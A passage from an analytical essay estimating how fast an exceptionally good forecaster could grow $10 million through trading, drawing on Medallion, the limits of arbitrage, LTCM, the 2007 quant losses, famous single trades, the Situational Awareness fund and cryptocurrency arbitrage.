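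Simons died in 2024, and Brown now runs the firm. Duprey argues in *The Greatest Fund Ever* (2026) that Medallion remains successful because its scientific culture and risk management have outlasted its founder. That is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement of a very secretive fund, and Zuckerman's year-by-year record ends in 2018.

### When exponential growth becomes linear

Suppose the forecaster with $10 million could never earn more than Medallion's $6.6 billion a year, or about $26 million per trading day. At 2% a day, it would reach this limit after 246 trading days, when it had $1.3 billion. From then on, its fortune would grow by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. It would need about 15 more years to reach $100 billion, compared with less than 11 more months without the limit.

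The general formula for the number of years is:

years = ln(K / starting capital) / (252 × ln(1 + r)) + (target − K) / P

Here r is the daily return, P is the highest possible yearly profit, and K = P / (252 × r) is the capital at which the forecaster earns P.

| Highest yearly profit | Capital when growth becomes linear | Time to reach it | Total time to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $660 million | $131 million | 6 months | 152 years |
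| $6.6 billion | $1.3 billion | 12 months | 16 years |
| $66 billion | $13 billion | 17 months | 2.8 years |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | 21 months | 1.9 years |

The last row uses the rough estimate of what all successful traders now earn. The limit matters far more than the daily return. With a limit of $6.6 billion, a forecaster who earned 1% a day would reach $100 billion only about a year later than one who earned 2%.

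A real strategy's percentage return would fall gradually, starting long before the limit, so the account would take longer to reach its highest yearly profit. But the forecaster could invest its spare money in ordinary shares. If those shares returned 10% a year, the 15 years of linear growth would shrink to a little under ten.

Medallion's record proves that a trader can beat the market for decades, but its $6.6 billion a year is not a limit for everyone. Hudson River Trading kept $7.4 billion in a single quarter this year, though part of that was payment for market making. A much better forecaster might also find strategies that Medallion could not, especially slower strategies or ones for larger markets, such as government bonds and currencies.

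Suppose a forecaster ranks American shares by how well they will do over the next year, buys the better half of a $50 trillion market and sells the other half short. If the better half beats the worse half by 24%, Novy-Marx and Velikov's formula gives a capacity of roughly $460 billion on each side. After price impact, the yearly profit would be about $55 billion, more than eight times Medallion's. With that capacity limit, the $10 million account would reach $100 billion in about three years.

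Such forecasts would be extraordinarily good. If the yearly returns of individual shares typically differ from the market's by 30%, perfect foresight would produce a gap of about 48%, and these forecasts would capture half of that. The calculation also assumes that other investors would keep trading as usual while one trader bought or sold short almost 2% of every large company. Renaissance's outside funds tried to make money from slower forecasts with much smaller positions, and they lost billions in 2020.

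## Surviving losses before a forecast proves right

A forecaster can be right about where a price will end up and still go broke before it gets there. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two futures contracts on the same German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the contracts are identical, the trader is certain to make 5,000 marks eventually. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks at once. A trader who doesn't have the money must close the position at a loss.

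### When investors withdraw at the worst time

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the investors who supply arbitrageurs with money can't judge the strategy itself, so they go by its results.

In the paper's numerical example, restated in dollars, a company has 10 million shares, each certain to be worth $100 eventually. Pessimistic investors will hold only $700 million worth. Arbitrageurs know the true value and invest all of their $200 million, so the price is $90.

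The pessimists then become gloomier and will hold only $600 million. The arbitrageurs could have kept the price at $80 with their original $200 million, but they have lost money, and their investors withdraw a further 20 cents for every dollar lost. The price falls to $76.36, and the arbitrageurs have to sell about 79,000 shares to cover the withdrawals. A buyer at that price will earn 31%, compared with 11% for someone who bought at $90.

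The other rows of the table apply the model's formula to different reactions by investors.

| Investors' response to each $1 lost | Price | Shares the arbitrageurs hold |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the $1 | $80.00 | 2.50 million |
| Do nothing | $77.14 | 2.22 million |
| Withdraw another $0.20 | $76.36 | 2.14 million |
| Withdraw another $1 | $72.00 | 1.67 million |
| Withdraw another $2 | $60.00 | None |

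Arbitrageurs who fear a second fall in price can keep some cash in reserve. In the paper's example, they do so if the probability of that fall is above 35%. At 50%, they hold back about $26 million, which lowers the first price to $87.43 but keeps the later price from falling below $77.66.

It is reasonable for investors to withdraw their money after losses, because they can't tell whether an arbitrageur is unlucky or incompetent. Some hedge funds prevent withdrawals for a fixed period, but investors want compensation for the risk of being stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates that, even with such agreements, the average manager of a new fund gives up about 1.5% a year in returns to build a reputation. An AI trading its own profits would have no outside investors to withdraw money, but its lenders could still demand theirs back.

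Mispricing can also persist without any withdrawals. J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that badly informed "noise traders" create a risk for everyone else, because their mistakes may push a price further from its true value before it recovers. Suppose a share that will eventually be worth $100 costs $90 today, and is equally likely to cost $100 or $80 in a year. A trader who must sell in a year has an expected profit of zero, despite knowing the true value. De Long and his co-authors also found that noise traders can earn more on average than better-informed traders, by holding more of the asset that their mistakes have made risky.

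### Two obvious mispricings

Mispricing is usually hard to prove, but Royal Dutch and Shell came close to a natural experiment. The two companies agreed in 1907 to combine their businesses and split the profits 60:40, so Royal Dutch should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora (1999) found that Royal Dutch was about 35% too cheap by this measure in the early 1980s and about 15% too expensive by the mid-1990s. Traders could easily buy one share and sell the other short, but nothing forced the prices back to the 1.5 ratio by any particular date. The companies merged their shares in 2005.

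In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and said it planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year. The owner of each 3Com share would receive about 1.525 Palm shares. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. At these prices, the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and had plenty of cash, was worth about minus $22 billion.

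Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler (2003) explain in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* why traders did not correct this mispricing at once. To do so, they had to borrow Palm shares and sell them short, but few shares were in circulation and most owners did not lend theirs. Traders could soon bet against Palm through options, but in mid-March the options implied a selling price of about $39 when the shares traded at about $55, which removed most of the profit. The gap took about two months to close. The forecast required only multiplication, and a more intelligent trader would not have found more shares to borrow.

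### The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the main American financial regulators, published the official account of its failure, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, in 1999.

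LTCM specialised in convergence trades, in which it bought a cheap asset and sold short a similar but more expensive one. For example, a 30-year government bond slightly older than the newest issue is harder to trade, so it might yield 0.1 percentage points more. That makes it about 1.4% cheaper, and a trader who buys it and sells the newer bond short earns 1.4% if the gap closes. With a leverage of 25, the trader gains 35% of their capital, or loses 35% if the gap doubles instead.

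The fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20% in 1997. It then gave investors back $2.7 billion, apparently without reducing its positions, and started 1998 with $4.8 billion. At the end of August its assets exceeded $125 billion, more than 25 times its January capital. It also held derivatives then with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion, including over $750 billion of swaps and $500 billion of futures. Face value is only the base for calculating payments, so the amount at risk was far smaller.

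LTCM was already losing money before the crisis. Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), puts the losses at about 7% in May and 10% in June. On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest ones, which was roughly the opposite of LTCM's portfolio. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone, according to Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*

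| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion | – |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion | −15% |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion | −44% |
| 23 September, before the rescue | about $0.4 billion | −83% |

LTCM had about 60,000 trades in many countries, but most were bets that gaps between safe and risky assets would narrow. Its models had not accounted for so many gaps widening together. It also could not sell quickly, because a few of its futures positions were well over a tenth of all the contracts outstanding.

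By early September, traders were widely discussing LTCM's troubles, and the firms it traded with knew many of its positions. One of LTCM's partners told the journalist Michael Lewis in 1999 that trades other traders didn't know about recovered quickly, while the known ones kept losing money. This pattern could mean that rivals were deliberately trading against LTCM. But LTCM's partners had an interest in blaming others, and the pattern would also appear if rivals with similar positions were selling to protect themselves.

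On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to invest $3.6 billion in LTCM in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but contributed no money. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted, so the firms were mainly protecting themselves. The original owners kept a stake worth about $400 million.

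Many of the trades did pay off for the new owners. Lowenstein reports that the fund lost another $750 million in the first weeks after the rescue, then recovered and returned about 10% in its first year. Other trades would have taken much longer to pay off. The gap between American swap rates and government bond yields, one of LTCM's biggest bets, was wider in 2000 than during the crisis. The fund had also bet that Royal Dutch shares, then 8% to 10% too expensive relative to Shell's, would move back into line, but the gap had widened to about 22% by the time it had to close the trade.

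By the time of its rescue, LTCM had lost about $4.4 billion, or only 3.5% of its $125 billion in assets. With the same mix of trades and a leverage of 10, it would have lost about 35% of its capital. If it had kept the $2.7 billion it gave back, it would still have had about $3 billion left.

### Similar funds sell together

In August 2007, losses spread among funds with no direct connection to one another. Many quantitative funds held hundreds of long and short positions meant to protect them from market-wide movements. From 7 to 9 August, some of the most successful of these funds lost more than they had thought possible. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%, including 8.7% at a Renaissance fund.

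Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and sold short the winners. Their basic version held $1 of long positions and $1 of short ones for each $1 of capital. They estimated that a fund in 2007 needed positions more than four times as large to match the strategy's average return in 1998, because competition had made the strategy less profitable. The last column shows the result with $4 on each side.

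| Date in August 2007 | Basic return | Return with four times the positions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its higher leverage would have ended the four days down about 7%. One that halved its positions on the evening of the 9th would have lost 16%, and one that sold everything would have lost 25%. Khandani and Lo think a large fund, perhaps facing losses on mortgages, sold its shares quickly and pushed prices against everyone with similar holdings. They call this explanation tentative, but the rapid rebound supports it, since bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day. In a follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), they used more detailed trading data and found that the selling had begun in July and that market makers also withdrew capital from 8 August.

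The same strategy had shown little sign of trouble in August 1998, when LTCM was failing. By 2007 many more funds were using it, with more borrowed money, so it was riskier than its past record suggested.

Crowding hurt hedge funds again in October 2026, this time in AI-related shares. After high American inflation figures and growing doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, hedge funds reversed all their net buying of AI shares since the start of 2025 in five trading sessions, according to NDTV Profit's *Hedge Funds Are Reversing Their AI Bets*. They sold existing holdings 3.5 times as fast as they added short positions, which suggests that most were reducing risk rather than betting on a fall. The Business Times' *Global hedge funds hammered by AI sell-off this week* reports that stock-picking funds lost 2.9% in the week to 15 October.

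A week later, funds with supposedly different methods fell together. On 22 October, stock pickers lost 1.4%, computer-driven funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to estimates in The Business Times' *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. A group of shares popular with hedge funds fell 4.2%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index fell 2.9%.

Estimates of hedge funds' average loss for October range from 1.2%, in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds lose 1.2% in October as macro strategies slump, Citco finds*, to 3%, in CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026). Some investors then withdrew money, much as Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts. cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) reports that Millennium, which also places money with outside managers, began withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two of them after losses.

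The selling continued, and prices did not recover within days as they had in 2007. The week of 16 November was hedge funds' worst since April 2025, according to L'Agefi's *Les hedge funds ont vécu leur pire semaine depuis avril 2025* (2026). Part of the fall reflected real news about inflation and AI spending, so many funds may have been wrong about what the shares were worth.

### What better forecasting would prevent

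A better forecaster would have avoided some of these losses by seeing that the usual estimates of risk were too low. It could also profit by predicting other traders' mistakes. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, a small trader who foresaw the second wave of pessimism would wait to buy at $76.36 and earn 31% instead of 11%. A trader who foresaw the selling of August 2007 could have stayed out for three days and bought just before the rebound.

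The conditions for forced selling are easier to predict than its timing. In the summer of 2007, a good forecaster might have worked out that many funds had borrowed too much to buy similar shares, and that mortgage losses could force one of them to sell. But when that happened probably depended on a private decision inside one firm. A forecaster with high leverage needs to get the timing right almost to the day.

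Forecasting helps less when the forecaster's own positions are large enough to move prices. LTCM could not close its largest trades without pushing prices further against itself, and a more successful forecaster would have even larger positions. Rivals could profit by predicting when that forecaster would have to sell.

A trader with its own money and no debt can usually wait for a forecast to prove right. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the basic strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week of 6 August 2007. But waiting doesn't help if the forecast is wrong, and short sellers still depend on whoever lends them the shares.

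Growth is also far slower without leverage. The earlier strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3.2 would make about $3.7 million on $10 million in a typical year and take nearly 15 years to reach $1 billion, whereas the full Kelly bet would make more than $1.6 billion in a typical year.

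## Fortunes made on single trades

A few traders have made $1 billion or more from a single forecast, in some cases within weeks. These trades are the best evidence that superior prediction can produce a fortune quickly, because the traders did not need thousands of small bets or decades of reinvestment.

### Sterling in 1992

In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, in which governments agreed to keep their currencies within set limits against one another. The pound's central rate was 2.95 German marks and its floor was about 2.78. If the pound fell to the floor, the Bank of England had to buy every pound offered at that price.

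By the summer of 1992 the pound was close to its floor. Germany had raised interest rates to control inflation after reunification, and Britain had to keep its own rates high to support the pound, even though it was in recession. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, expected the government to stop defending the pound. Soros urged him to bet much more against the currency.

Suppose the fund borrowed $10 billion worth of pounds and sold them for marks. If Britain held the floor, the pound might recover by 1%, and the fund would lose about $100 million plus some interest. If Britain gave up the floor, the pound might fall by 10%, and the fund would make $1 billion. On average, the bet makes money if the chance of a devaluation is above about 9%. Selling this many pounds would normally push the price down, but the Bank had promised to buy any amount at the floor price.

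On 16 September the Bank raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. The increases barely deterred sellers, since borrowing pounds at 15% a year costs only about 0.04% a day. Britain left the mechanism that evening, and within weeks the pound was worth about 2.50 marks. Soros told *The Times* that his position had been worth almost $10 billion. His profit was about $1 billion. The Bank had spent its foreign currency on pounds that then lost value, so taxpayers bore much of the loss. The Treasury later put the cost at £3.3 billion.

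### Subprime mortgages in 2007

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of "subprime" mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit, and sold bonds backed by the repayments. Some bonds took losses before others. Suppose one bond absorbs any losses between 7% and 8% of the pool, and half of each defaulted loan is lost. If 10% of borrowers default, the pool loses 5% and the bond pays in full. If 16% default, the pool loses 8% and the bond is worthless.

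A credit default swap insures against losses on a bond, and the buyer does not have to own the bond. The table shows the payoff from insuring $100 million of these bonds for 1% a year.

| Outcome | Premiums paid | Payment received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds lose 80% after two years | $2 million | $80 million | $78 million |
| No losses in five years | $5 million | 0 | −$5 million |

If these were the only outcomes, the insurance would be worth buying whenever the chance of the first was above 6%. Many banks and insurers thought the chance was far lower, because they assumed in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once.

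Gregory Zuckerman's *The Greatest Trade Ever* (2009) reports that John Paulson's hedge fund firm made about $15 billion in 2007, mainly from these swaps, and that Paulson personally made nearly $4 billion. In one deal, Goldman Sachs let Paulson's firm help choose the mortgage bonds, then sold investors the other side of the bet without telling them about the firm's role. Goldman paid $550 million in 2010 to settle the regulator's charges.

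Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, began buying the swaps in 2005, before Paulson. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) describes how many of Burry's investors wanted their money back after his fund lost about 18% in 2006, a good year for shares. Burry refused to release the money tied up in the swaps, and some investors threatened to sue. If he had let them withdraw, he would have had to sell most of the swaps before they paid. The bet eventually made more than $700 million for his investors and about $100 million for him.

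### Credit insurance in 2020

In late February 2020, Bill Ackman expected COVID-19 to cause a panic, so his firm, Pershing Square, bought swaps on broad groups of corporate bonds. The firm paid $27 million in premiums and commissions and received $2.6 billion when it sold the swaps in March.

Ackman could profit without the bonds defaulting. Insurance on an index of financially sound American companies cost about 0.5% a year in February and about 1.5% at its peak in March. Locking in the lower price for five years saved 1% of the insured sum a year, worth a little under 5% in total. A $2.6 billion profit suggests that Ackman insured roughly $55 billion of bonds. Insuring that much at 0.5% a year costs about $23 million a month, close to what he paid.

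His return of almost a hundredfold is misleading because he could have lost far more than $27 million. If the panic had never come and the price of insurance had slipped to 0.4%, he would have lost about $260 million selling the swaps. That was still a small risk for the possible gain. The profit also roughly offset the losses on his firm's shares, so the firm ended up not much richer.

### Conditions for such a large profit

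The three traders all found very large markets in which they could lose much less than they stood to gain.

| Trade | Who took the other side | Likely loss if wrong | What moved the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 1992 | A central bank carrying out government policy | About 1% of the position | Britain's exit from the mechanism |
| Subprime, 2007 | Banks and insurers with poor models of house prices | The yearly premium | Mortgage defaults |
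| Corporate credit, 2020 | Investors who underestimated the virus | Premiums and a small fall in the swaps' price | Lockdowns |

Such one-sided odds justify much larger bets than ordinary trading does. For a 50% chance of winning ten times the stake, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 45% of capital, compared with 10% for the even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning. In each case an event also forced the price to move. The mispricing of Royal Dutch and Shell lasted for decades partly because no such event was due.

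### Similar bets that failed

Famous winners are a biased sample, since many traders have made similar bets and lost. For example, selling Japanese government bonds short became known as the "widow-maker". Around 2010, Japan's government debt was about twice the country's yearly output, and traders such as Kyle Bass, who had profited from the subprime crash, expected investors to demand much higher interest rates. Instead, the yield on ten-year bonds fell from about 1.3% in early 2010 to below zero in 2016, which meant their prices rose.

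The Bank of Japan bought these bonds for reasons other than profit, just as the Bank of England had bought pounds. But the Bank of England paid in foreign currency and could run out of it, whereas the Bank of Japan paid in yen, which it can create. Japan's ten-year yield did not rise above 1% again until 2024, too late for most of the traders who had bet in 2010 that it would rise.

Bass also bet against the Hong Kong dollar, which the authorities have tied to the American dollar since 1983. According to press reports, a fund he started in 2020 would pay investors 64 times their money if the currency fell by 40% within 18 months, and nothing if the link held. The link did hold, and Hong Kong's position was much stronger than Britain's in 1992, because it had enough foreign currency to back all the notes and bank reserves it issued.

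The bet may have been sound even though it failed. If the true chance of that fall was 5%, the expected return was excellent. But the Kelly bet would be only 3.5% of capital, and the long-run growth rate about 2.5% per bet. Long-shot bets like this are therefore a slow way to get rich, unless the forecaster knows much more precisely when they will pay off.

Losses on concentrated bets can be as large as the famous gains. CNA's *With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again* reports that the hedge fund Amaranth went out of business after losing $6.4 billion on natural gas. Paulson's record after 2007 was much weaker, and one of his main funds lost about half its value in 2011.

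### A decade of perfect single trades

No one has a reliable count of such opportunities. The sterling, subprime and 2020 trades came about once a decade. The collapse of the Thai baht in 1997, the fall in technology shares in 2000, the Swiss franc's sudden rise in 2015 and the rise in interest rates in 2022 bring the total to seven in about 30 years. A better forecaster would presumably find some that everyone missed, so five a decade is a reasonable guess.

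The next table gives estimates of the most one trader could have made from each of the three main examples. For sterling, the limit is the Treasury's estimate of its loss. For the others, the limit is four times what the best-known winner made, since larger purchases would have raised the price of insurance and warned the sellers.

| Trade | Profit of the best-known winner | Rough maximum for one trader |
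|---|---|---|
| Sterling | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Subprime | $15 billion | $60 billion |
| Corporate credit | $2.6 billion | $10 billion |

The maximum profit averages about $25 billion per trade. Five such trades in a decade would earn $125 billion, or about $12.5 billion a year, nearly twice the $6.6 billion that Medallion would make on $10 billion of capital at its average return before fees. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it would have to be wrong by much more to make growth of 2% a day plausible. At that rate, $10 million would become $125 billion in about 23 months.

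A forecaster that started with only $10 million would earn less because its first bets would be small. Suppose it stakes 20% of its capital each time and receives 40 times its stake, as in the subprime example. It would have $88 million after one trade and $6.8 billion after three. The $25 billion limit would apply to the last two trades, so it would end the decade with about $57 billion.

### Are markets mispricing AI?

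In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors were not expecting transformative AI, meaning AI that either causes explosive economic growth or threatens human survival. Their evidence was the long-term real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be very rich soon, or dead, have little reason to save. If many people expected this, savings would become scarce and borrowers would have to pay more for them. In a standard model:

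real interest rate = impatience + (preference for smooth consumption × growth rate)

If impatience is 1% and the preference is set to 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They estimated that in the second case traders could make at least $1 trillion from American government bonds alone.

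A trader could make this bet by selling long-term bonds short. An inflation-protected bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $62 at a real rate of 1.6% and $31 at 4%.

Critics reply that even a trader who was sure of the forecast might be unable to profit from it. Suppose an asset pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If everyone will then be dead, or too rich to care about $100, nobody will want to hold the asset on the last day before it pays, so nobody will want to buy it earlier either. A bet on interest rates pays sooner only if tens of millions of ordinary savers change their behaviour while money still matters. A few well-informed investors cannot cause that change by spending more themselves.

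This is a good objection to using interest rates as a forecast of AI, but it depends on money becoming worthless. Many investors expect property to keep its value, at least for a while, and they can buy shares in AI companies instead of betting on interest rates. The older essay *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* noted that shares in Google's owner, Alphabet, rose only about 4% around the time its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, compared with 2% for an index of technology shares. The essay took this as evidence that investors confidently rejected a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years. Its other observation, that betting on AI was easy, has proved more accurate. Shares in the chip company Nvidia rose more than a hundredfold between AlphaGo's victory and the end of 2025, but Alphabet's rose less than tenfold, so a trader also had to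 predict which company would profit.

### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that people were underestimating how quickly AI would change the economy, and the same year he founded a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, based on that forecast. The fund began with just over $100 million and had just over $4 billion at the start of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile account of his latest letter to investors. Some of that growth probably came from new deposits. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund then returned 439% in six months.

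In July the fund lost 67%. It began the month with $1.60 of long positions and $1 of short positions for each $1 of capital. With those positions, a 35% fall in the shares it owned and a 10% rise in those it had sold short would cause a 66% loss. Several of its main holdings fell by half or more, while software shares it had sold short rose. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* reports that Aschenbrenner compared what followed to a bank run, in which shares publicly linked to the fund came under extra selling pressure.

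As lenders demanded their money, Situational Awareness sold most of its $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel at a 10% discount, according to *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (The Daily Upside, 2026). Over about the next week, three of the fund's former main holdings rose 19% to 47%. *Ken Griffin's Citadel unwinds over 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio* (Sen and Basil, 2026) reports that Citadel had resold more than 80% of what it bought by 21 August.

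Press estimates of the fund's peak size go as high as $45 billion. But after losing 67% in July, it reportedly had $8 billion to $10 billion left, which implies that it started the month with $24 billion to $30 billion and lost $16 billion to $20 billion. Its market was large enough for a huge bet, but its potential losses had no cap, and no event was due by a particular date that would prove it right.

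Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* gives the fund's return from January through September as 88.5% after fees. By the end of September, $100 invested at the start of January had become about $189, while $100 invested at the start of July had become $35. The overall gain is weak evidence that the market had underestimated AI, because a leveraged bet on one group of shares can produce such returns by luck.

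The fund began buying listed shares again in September. Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, puts its reported positions at $1.58 billion, though about two-thirds of that is the value of shares underlying its options, not money it had invested. Its largest shareholding was $441 million of the data-centre company SharonAI, whose shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept its stake, it lost about $256 million, or roughly 3% of its remaining capital.

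Aschenbrenner now predicts superintelligence by 2028, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he is considering returning to leverage. If he does, he could again be right about AI and still lose most of the money before 2028.

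## Profits in cryptocurrency markets

A forecaster with little money might do better in a young market, where prices are less accurate and fewer professionals compete. Cryptocurrencies are the best recent example. In 2017 the price of bitcoin, the largest of them, rose from less than $1,000 to almost $20,000. People traded it on dozens of exchanges, often at very different prices.

### Price gaps between countries

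*Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) covers 34 exchanges in 19 countries from January 2017 to February 2018. Average prices on exchanges in the same country usually differed by no more than 1%, but the gaps between countries were much larger.

| Region compared with the United States | Average bitcoin price gap, winter 2017–18 | Potential arbitrage profit, November 2017 to February 2018 |
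|---|---|---|
| Korea | more than 15% | $1,275 million |
| Japan | about 10% | $675 million |
| Europe | about 3% | $25 million |

To estimate the profits, they looked at each second in which the gap was above 2%. They generally multiplied the gap by the amount of bitcoin that people were selling in the cheap region or buying in the expensive one, whichever was smaller. They call the total of about $2 billion a minimum, but it may be too high, because an arbitrageur selling in Korea would have displaced other sellers, who would have had to accept lower prices.

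Collecting the profit would also have been very hard. Suppose a bitcoin costs $10,000 in the United States and the equivalent of $12,000 in Korea. A trader buys one in America, sends it to a Korean exchange, which takes about an hour, and sells it for won. To repeat the trade, the trader has to get the won out of Korea and change them into dollars. Korean residents and companies had to justify sending more than $50,000 abroad in a year, and the authorities could refuse. For much of that winter, the potential profit from Korea averaged about $20 million a day. With a gap of 20%, earning that much would have required moving $120 million out of the country each day, as much as 2,400 people could send in a year without having to justify it.

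Converting won into another cryptocurrency and sending that abroad did not help, because other cryptocurrencies were about as overpriced in Korea. When bitcoin's price in ordinary money was over 20% higher in Korea than abroad, the bitcoin price of ether, another large cryptocurrency, differed by only about 3%. The same exchanges handled both kinds of trade, so this is strong evidence that the main obstacle was moving ordinary money across borders.

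A large trader paid 0.5% to 0.75% in fees for a round trip, which was too little to explain the gaps. The risk of losing money held on an exchange was more serious, since hackers had stolen 650,000 bitcoins from the exchange Mt. Gox and its customers. But exchanges within Korea had similar prices despite differing in quality. Makarov and Schoar think this risk mattered mostly because it kept out large institutions, which could probably have found ways around the currency rules.

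On average, a price gap between countries closed in less than two days, and none lasted more than a month. The gaps also shrank over time. A later version of *Building Trust Takes Time* (2018) reports an average gap of about 0.33% across 120 pairs of exchanges from January 2018 to October 2019. *Fragmentation, Price Formation, and Cross-Impact in Bitcoin Markets* (2021) finds that some apparent arbitrage opportunities disappear after trading fees.

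*Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025) re-examined a strategy of buying bitcoin in markets where it was cheap and selling it in markets where it was expensive. When the test included only markets where an investor could realistically trade, the weekly return fell to about one-eighteenth of the original estimate. The paper attributes even this smaller return to risk, because the expensive markets tended to fall further in bad times.

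### Alameda Research's trade with Japan

Sam Bankman-Fried, a former Jane Street trader, co-founded Alameda Research in 2017 to profit from these gaps, which anyone could see by comparing prices online. He first considered Korea, where the premium reached 50%, but could not make the trade work on a useful scale. In Japan the premium peaked at about 15%, and a round trip took up to a day. BeInCrypto quotes him as saying that the trade made "literally 10% per weekday".

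Getting the money back was again the hard part. Fisher's *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (2022), a promotional profile published by an investor in Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, describes withdrawal limits, citizenship requirements and banks that suspected money laundering. Alameda needed a Japanese graduate student to open an account at a rural bank, the only one willing to process the payments. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried said that half the work in some of the firm's crypto trades was "operational".

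At 10% a weekday, $500,000 would grow to $20 million in 39 weekdays and to $1 billion in 80, but the Japanese trade never came close to the larger sum. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Quant Shop With Ties to FTX Powers Bankman-Fried's Empire* (2022), Alameda sent at most $15 million a day between the two countries, for a daily profit of $1.5 million. The price gap closed within weeks, after the firm had earned about $20 million. The Daily Hodl's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX/Alameda Empire Faced Turbulence Years Before Implosion* (2023), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the profit at $10 million to $30 million and adds that an algorithm Alameda built to forecast prices lost money.

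Even so, Alameda grew very quickly at first. It started with $500,000 and made about $15 million in four months, according to internal documents described in Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s hedge fund was always a disaster* (2022). At 2% a trading day, $500,000 would have grown to only about $2.6 million in that time. Alameda grew faster than the $10 million example for a while, though borrowed money may have helped towards the end.

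Alameda had borrowed more than $100 million in early 2018, at 43% interest. Bankman-Fried called this "a small price to pay" when it was easy to make 1% a day. But even at its peak, the Japanese trade had used only $15 million a day. Within a month of borrowing the money, Alameda lost about $20 million. Interest and a lender's fee made up $11.2 million of the loss, and most of the rest came from unhedged positions and from coins that the firm had misplaced while moving them between exchanges. The lenders demanded their money back in March, and Alameda returned about 80% of it.

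### Arbitrage in a single transaction

A trader can avoid banks by using exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public record to which a network of computers adds blocks of transactions. Each exchange holds a pool of two currencies. In the simplest design, it sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees. If the pool holds 1,000 ether and $3 million in dollar-backed tokens, ether costs $3,000. Buying ether removes it from the pool and adds tokens, which raises the price of ether.

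Suppose a second pool holds 1,000 ether and $3.15 million, so its price is 5% higher, and both exchanges charge a fee of 0.3%. A trading program, or bot, can put the following steps into one transaction:

1. Buy 10.7 ether from the first pool for about $32,580.
2. Sell the ether to the second pool for about $33,280.
3. Check that the bot has more money than it started with. If it doesn't, the whole transaction fails, and neither trade takes place.

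The bot makes about $700. Its trades narrow the price gap to about 0.6%, too small to cover the fees on another trade.

The bot can borrow the $32,580 from a lending pool at the start of the transaction and repay it at the end. If it can't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan. A good bot could therefore start with almost no capital, although it may still have to pay a small fee when a transaction fails.

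Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is profit from choosing or ordering the transactions in a block. Most individual gains are tiny. *The Origins of MEV* (2026) gives an example in which two trades made $0.24.

### How competition divides the gain

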